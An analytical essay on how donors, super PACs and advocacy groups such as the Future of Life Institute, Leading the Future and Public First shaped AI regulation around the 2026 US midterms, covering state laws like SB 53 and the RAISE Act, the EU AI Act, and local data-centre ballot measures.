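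Neither kind of charity may support or oppose a candidate, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. Donors who want to do so can give to a social welfare organisation, which may lobby without limit and campaign as long as campaigning is not its main activity. They can also give to a super PAC, a committee that spends on elections without coordinating with candidates. Super PACs may accept unlimited sums from people, companies and unions but nothing from foreign nationals, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

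| Organisation | Lobbying | Campaigning for candidates | Are its donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | In effect banned | Banned | Yes |
| Public charity | Limited | Banned | Usually not |
| Social welfare organisation | Unlimited | Allowed, if not its main activity | Usually not |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited | Yes, unless a non-profit passes the money on |

These rules make philanthropists weaker in politics than their wealth suggests. Good Ventures cannot spend any of its $10 billion on an election. Moskovitz could give his own money, but Tallinn, who openly wants to restrict AI, cannot give to a super PAC because he is an Estonian living in Estonia.

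### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, is one of the richest groups campaigning against the race to superhuman AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper. The institute probably could not have sold them all at that price, since a large sale pushes the price down, but even half that sum would be far more than any political group has spent on AI. As a charity, however, the institute cannot spend money on candidates, and much of its best-known work aims to change public opinion.

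In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

The letter may still have had some effect. Within two months, the White House had summoned the heads of the leading AI companies, and Sam Altman had testified to the Senate. But ChatGPT had reached about 100 million users by then, which gave politicians enough reason to pay attention even without the letter. The letter made the idea of a pause familiar, though Senator Blumenthal and others soon dismissed a pause as unrealistic.

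In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement that made a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but no country has adopted the ban. The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe, or ever. That figure is probably too high, because the institute is an advocacy group and chose the questions.

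### Two political networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

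It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. The method is to raise a very large sum and spend some of it against a few candidates who favour strict rules, to discourage other politicians from supporting such rules.

Public First, which supports tighter rules, started a few months later to oppose it, with a target of about $50 million. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that nobody spend the money on elections. The gifts include $20 million announced in 2026. The condition restricts Anthropic's money more than it restricts Public First, because if the gifts pay for lobbying, Public First can ask other donors to pay for elections.

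Neither network wants to halt AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both as openly promoting AI and relying largely on tech industry money. Public First's victories would therefore mostly bring more safety requirements. Supporters of a moratorium had no network of similar size in these elections.

### A contest that money decides

Economists often model political fights as contests in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one side spends x and the other y, the first side wins with probability:

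x / (x + y)

In the model, Public First would win 29% of the time if it spent its target of $50 million against Leading the Future's $125 million. Another $10 million would raise that to 32%. The same $10 million would add only two points if both sides had already spent $125 million, so a weaker side has a good reason to spend.

Leading the Future did not spend most of the money it had announced. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's post-election totals, while Public First reported spending more than $63 million. With those figures, the model puts Public First's chance at 54%. Stan cites a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, but that counts only races for Congress and leaves out, for example, the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

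| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of influence, because a network can raise its rate by giving to candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, which claimed success in about 92% of its 2026 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent heavily on safe seats. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

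### The race against Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the state's main AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to keep him out of Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Under the model, Bores would have had a 65% chance of winning, but he came second.

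One defeat doesn't show that a 65% forecast was wrong, and the calculation leaves out the money the candidates raised themselves. It also assumes the race was about AI policy, which was only part of it. The winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. Leading the Future therefore removed a well-known opponent without getting a friendlier vote in Congress.

Its larger aim was presumably to frighten other legislators, but the victory may have backfired. NDTV Profit reports that the victory mobilised supporters of AI safety, and that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October the investor Ron Conway, another of its donors, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

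### When voters outweigh money

The November elections suggest that spending alone doesn't decide who wins. Musk gave $486 million to Republican candidates and committees, more than any other donor. Only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). At least $215 million of his money supported Ken Paxton, who got just under 43% of the vote in the Texas Senate race.

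Sherrod Brown's two Senate races in Ohio are easier to compare. He lost in 2024, and Fairshake took credit. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million in 2026 to keep him out of the Senate, more than it had ever spent on one race. Brown won while campaigning against data centres.

The main change between those two elections was that voters had become angry with Trump and worried about the economy. Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate, and many well-funded candidates lost simply because they were Republicans. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline." Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points, but nobody can tell how many votes she lost because of the nickname.

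The model can allow for public opinion by multiplying one side's spending by a number a, which represents how much further its money goes:

ax / (ax + y)

If voters' sympathy makes each safety dollar worth 2.5 industry dollars, $50 million in safety money matches $125 million in industry money, and the chances are even. In a year when a safety dollar is worth far more or far less than an industry dollar, extra money hardly changes the result. Money probably matters most in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot choose by party. Leading the Future gave a similar reason for concentrating on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

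### What the public wants

Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in NBC polling called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The 56% figure probably overstates how much the issue decided votes, because people who are asked about an issue tend to say it matters. HR NEWS notes that AI did not rank high among voting issues in other polls.

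People also oppose AI for different reasons. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) cites an August survey in which 75% opposed data centres in their own communities. Many of them worry about electricity bills, water or noise, and some would accept a data centre in another state. A funder who wants an international limit on training cannot count all of them as supporters.

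Supporters of AI safety rules and opponents of data centres can take opposite sides on a candidate, as they did with Rhett Marques in his Alabama race against Shomari Figures. Public First's network, which wants AI safety rules, spent $960,000 to help Marques win the Republican primary, White reports. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, then spent $300,000 on advertisements attacking him for supporting data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Opponents of data centres helped Figures defeat him.

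Incidents can change public opinion faster than advertising. Public concern grew during 2026 as people learned of several AI-enabled cyberattacks. But legislators who suddenly want to act need a bill, and writing one takes lawyers and technical experts. Donors can pay for that work in advance through groups that can legally lobby. Similarly, research on securing Soviet weapons was already available when Congress wanted it in 1991.

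### Passing a law is harder than blocking one

A bill has to pass the House and the Senate, then get the president's signature. If its supporters had a 29% chance at each of these three steps, they would succeed about 2% of the time, and at 54% they would succeed about 16% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic because they treat the steps as independent, when a popular bill tends to do well at all of them. But opponents need to stop a bill at only one step, so a network can lose many elections and still prevent new rules.

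Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Leading the Future wants a national law that overrides state laws, but that would also need 60 votes. The requirement that makes federal limits on AI hard to pass therefore also protects the limits that states have already passed.

Funding a winning candidate does not guarantee their vote. Byron Donalds won in Florida with over $2 million in support from Leading the Future, then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

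A campaign for a law can be worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a $50 million campaign adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of passing a law that would delay advanced AI by six months. The expected delay is about 0.18 days, or four hours. Per dollar, that is at least 14 times the delay the field could get by spending its entire $1.85 billion on removing chips and researchers, even if nobody replaced them. The tenth of a point is a guess, and the expected delay is proportional to it.

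### The state laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

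SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can comply without delaying a training run. The law might slow a company indirectly if its published plan promises a pause, because the company would then have to keep that promise or explain why it changed the plan.

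New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. One Illinois law goes further in a narrow field by barring companies from offering therapy through AI instead of a licensed professional. The law bans one use of AI models but does not limit how powerful they become.

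Private money clearly contributed to California's law. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports, were among its official sponsors, meaning they helped draft and promote it. The law might have passed without them, since Newsom had appointed an expert panel after vetoing the 2024 bill, and Anthropic endorsed the new one. Donors probably helped determine what the law contains and perhaps when it passed, but they did not get the stronger provisions of the 2024 bill.

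### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. This was the most decisive federal victory so far for supporters of AI regulation, and it came before either political network existed. State officials of both parties, child safety groups and country musicians who feared being imitated by AI had all opposed the provision. Donors paid some of the organisations that lobbied against it, but the margin was so large that the vote would probably have gone the same way without their money.

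In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still want Congress to act. The political networks were still fighting over this in November 2026. If state laws stay in force, a large state could later pass something stricter, but keeping them does not in itself slow development.

### Europe

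The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in Europe. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

The Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which is a stronger power than California or New York has. The threat could delay a European release, but the developer could keep training the next model and selling the current one elsewhere. So the Act slows the spread of AI more directly than it slows AI research.

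The Commission's first draft, in 2021, paid little attention to general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute campaigned early for the law to include them, and the final version did. But ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and a law on AI that ignored it would have been hard to defend. The institute could help with the drafting because it had studied the problem before most politicians noticed it. France, Germany and Italy still tried to weaken the rules in late 2023, after lobbying by European AI companies.

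### Local limits on data centres

The rules that come closest to restricting AI's inputs are local. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). About half the measures were in Ohio, where the cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted more than three to one for outright bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings.

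Most of the measures were milder than a ban. A common one, especially in the Midwest, caps a site's power demand at 25 megawatts. If each AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, such a site could run about 12,500 chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000, so a national 25-megawatt cap would seriously hinder developers unless they could link many sites.

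Only a few dozen of the more than 19,000 American municipalities have adopted limits on data centres. Some are pauses of only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A ten-year ban in Kansas applies to data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so a company might avoid it by cooling its chips with less water. Companies can also build in the next county. National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable as new ones get harder to build, so the limits may benefit companies that built early.

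Rules that covered a wider area would be harder to avoid. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres, and campaigners in Ohio may try again to put a statewide measure on the ballot. If enough places adopted limits at once, developers would have to wait for land and electricity that are already scarce.

As far as anyone can tell, these victories owed little to rich donors. Mother Jones reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half the measures. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, though that figure comes from one side and may be exaggerated. The campaigners won almost everywhere, whereas the contest model would give them a 1% chance in each vote if they were outspent 100 to 1, and only 17% at 5 to 1.

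Local fights over data centres resemble the Beyond Coal campaign, in which organisers opposed coal plants one at a time. A donor could similarly pay for help to contest permits and take part in utility hearings, work that often doesn't count as lobbying. But outside money might damage the cause, since the campaigners appeal to people partly as neighbours opposing a distant company.

| Measure | Does it slow AI development? | Evidence that private money mattered |
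|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Barely | Donor-funded groups sponsored the bill |
| New York's RAISE Act | Barely | Some, but Bores and other legislators led it |
| Illinois therapy law | No | None from AI safety donors |
| Senate vote of July 2025 | Not by itself | Weak |
| EU AI Act | Slightly, by delaying releases | Early campaigning, helped by ChatGPT |
| Local data-centre limits | In some places | Weak |

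### Do donors buy these policies?

Critics accuse AI safety donors of buying influence, partly because some of that influence is hard to see. For example, the Horizon Institute for Public Service has used money from Coefficient Giving to place AI experts in congressional offices and federal agencies. This is legal and does not count as lobbying, and Congress needs people who understand AI. But a donor who pays for a legislator's advisers can influence which dangers the legislator hears about first, even if nobody tells the advisers what to say.

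Industry does not always outspend the supporters of binding limits on AI, although its greater spending is the usual explanation for why such limits are hard to win. In the contest between the two AI networks, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more. A large part of that side's money came from Anthropic, a company that would have to follow the rules and might prefer ones that its competitors find harder to meet, so the contest was not simply between industry and outside funders. There is still evidence for the usual explanation. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least a fifth of all contributions to candidates for the state legislature, according to an analysis that Mother Jones cites. Industry also employs far more lobbyists.

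The wider objection to unaccountable wealth is about whether donors may fairly influence the law, and comparing what each side spends does not settle that. Voters can judge better when they know who is paying. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors, and the non-profit that received Anthropic's gift does not have to name its other donors either. A safety group could choose to name all its donors, though it would lose those who want to stay anonymous.
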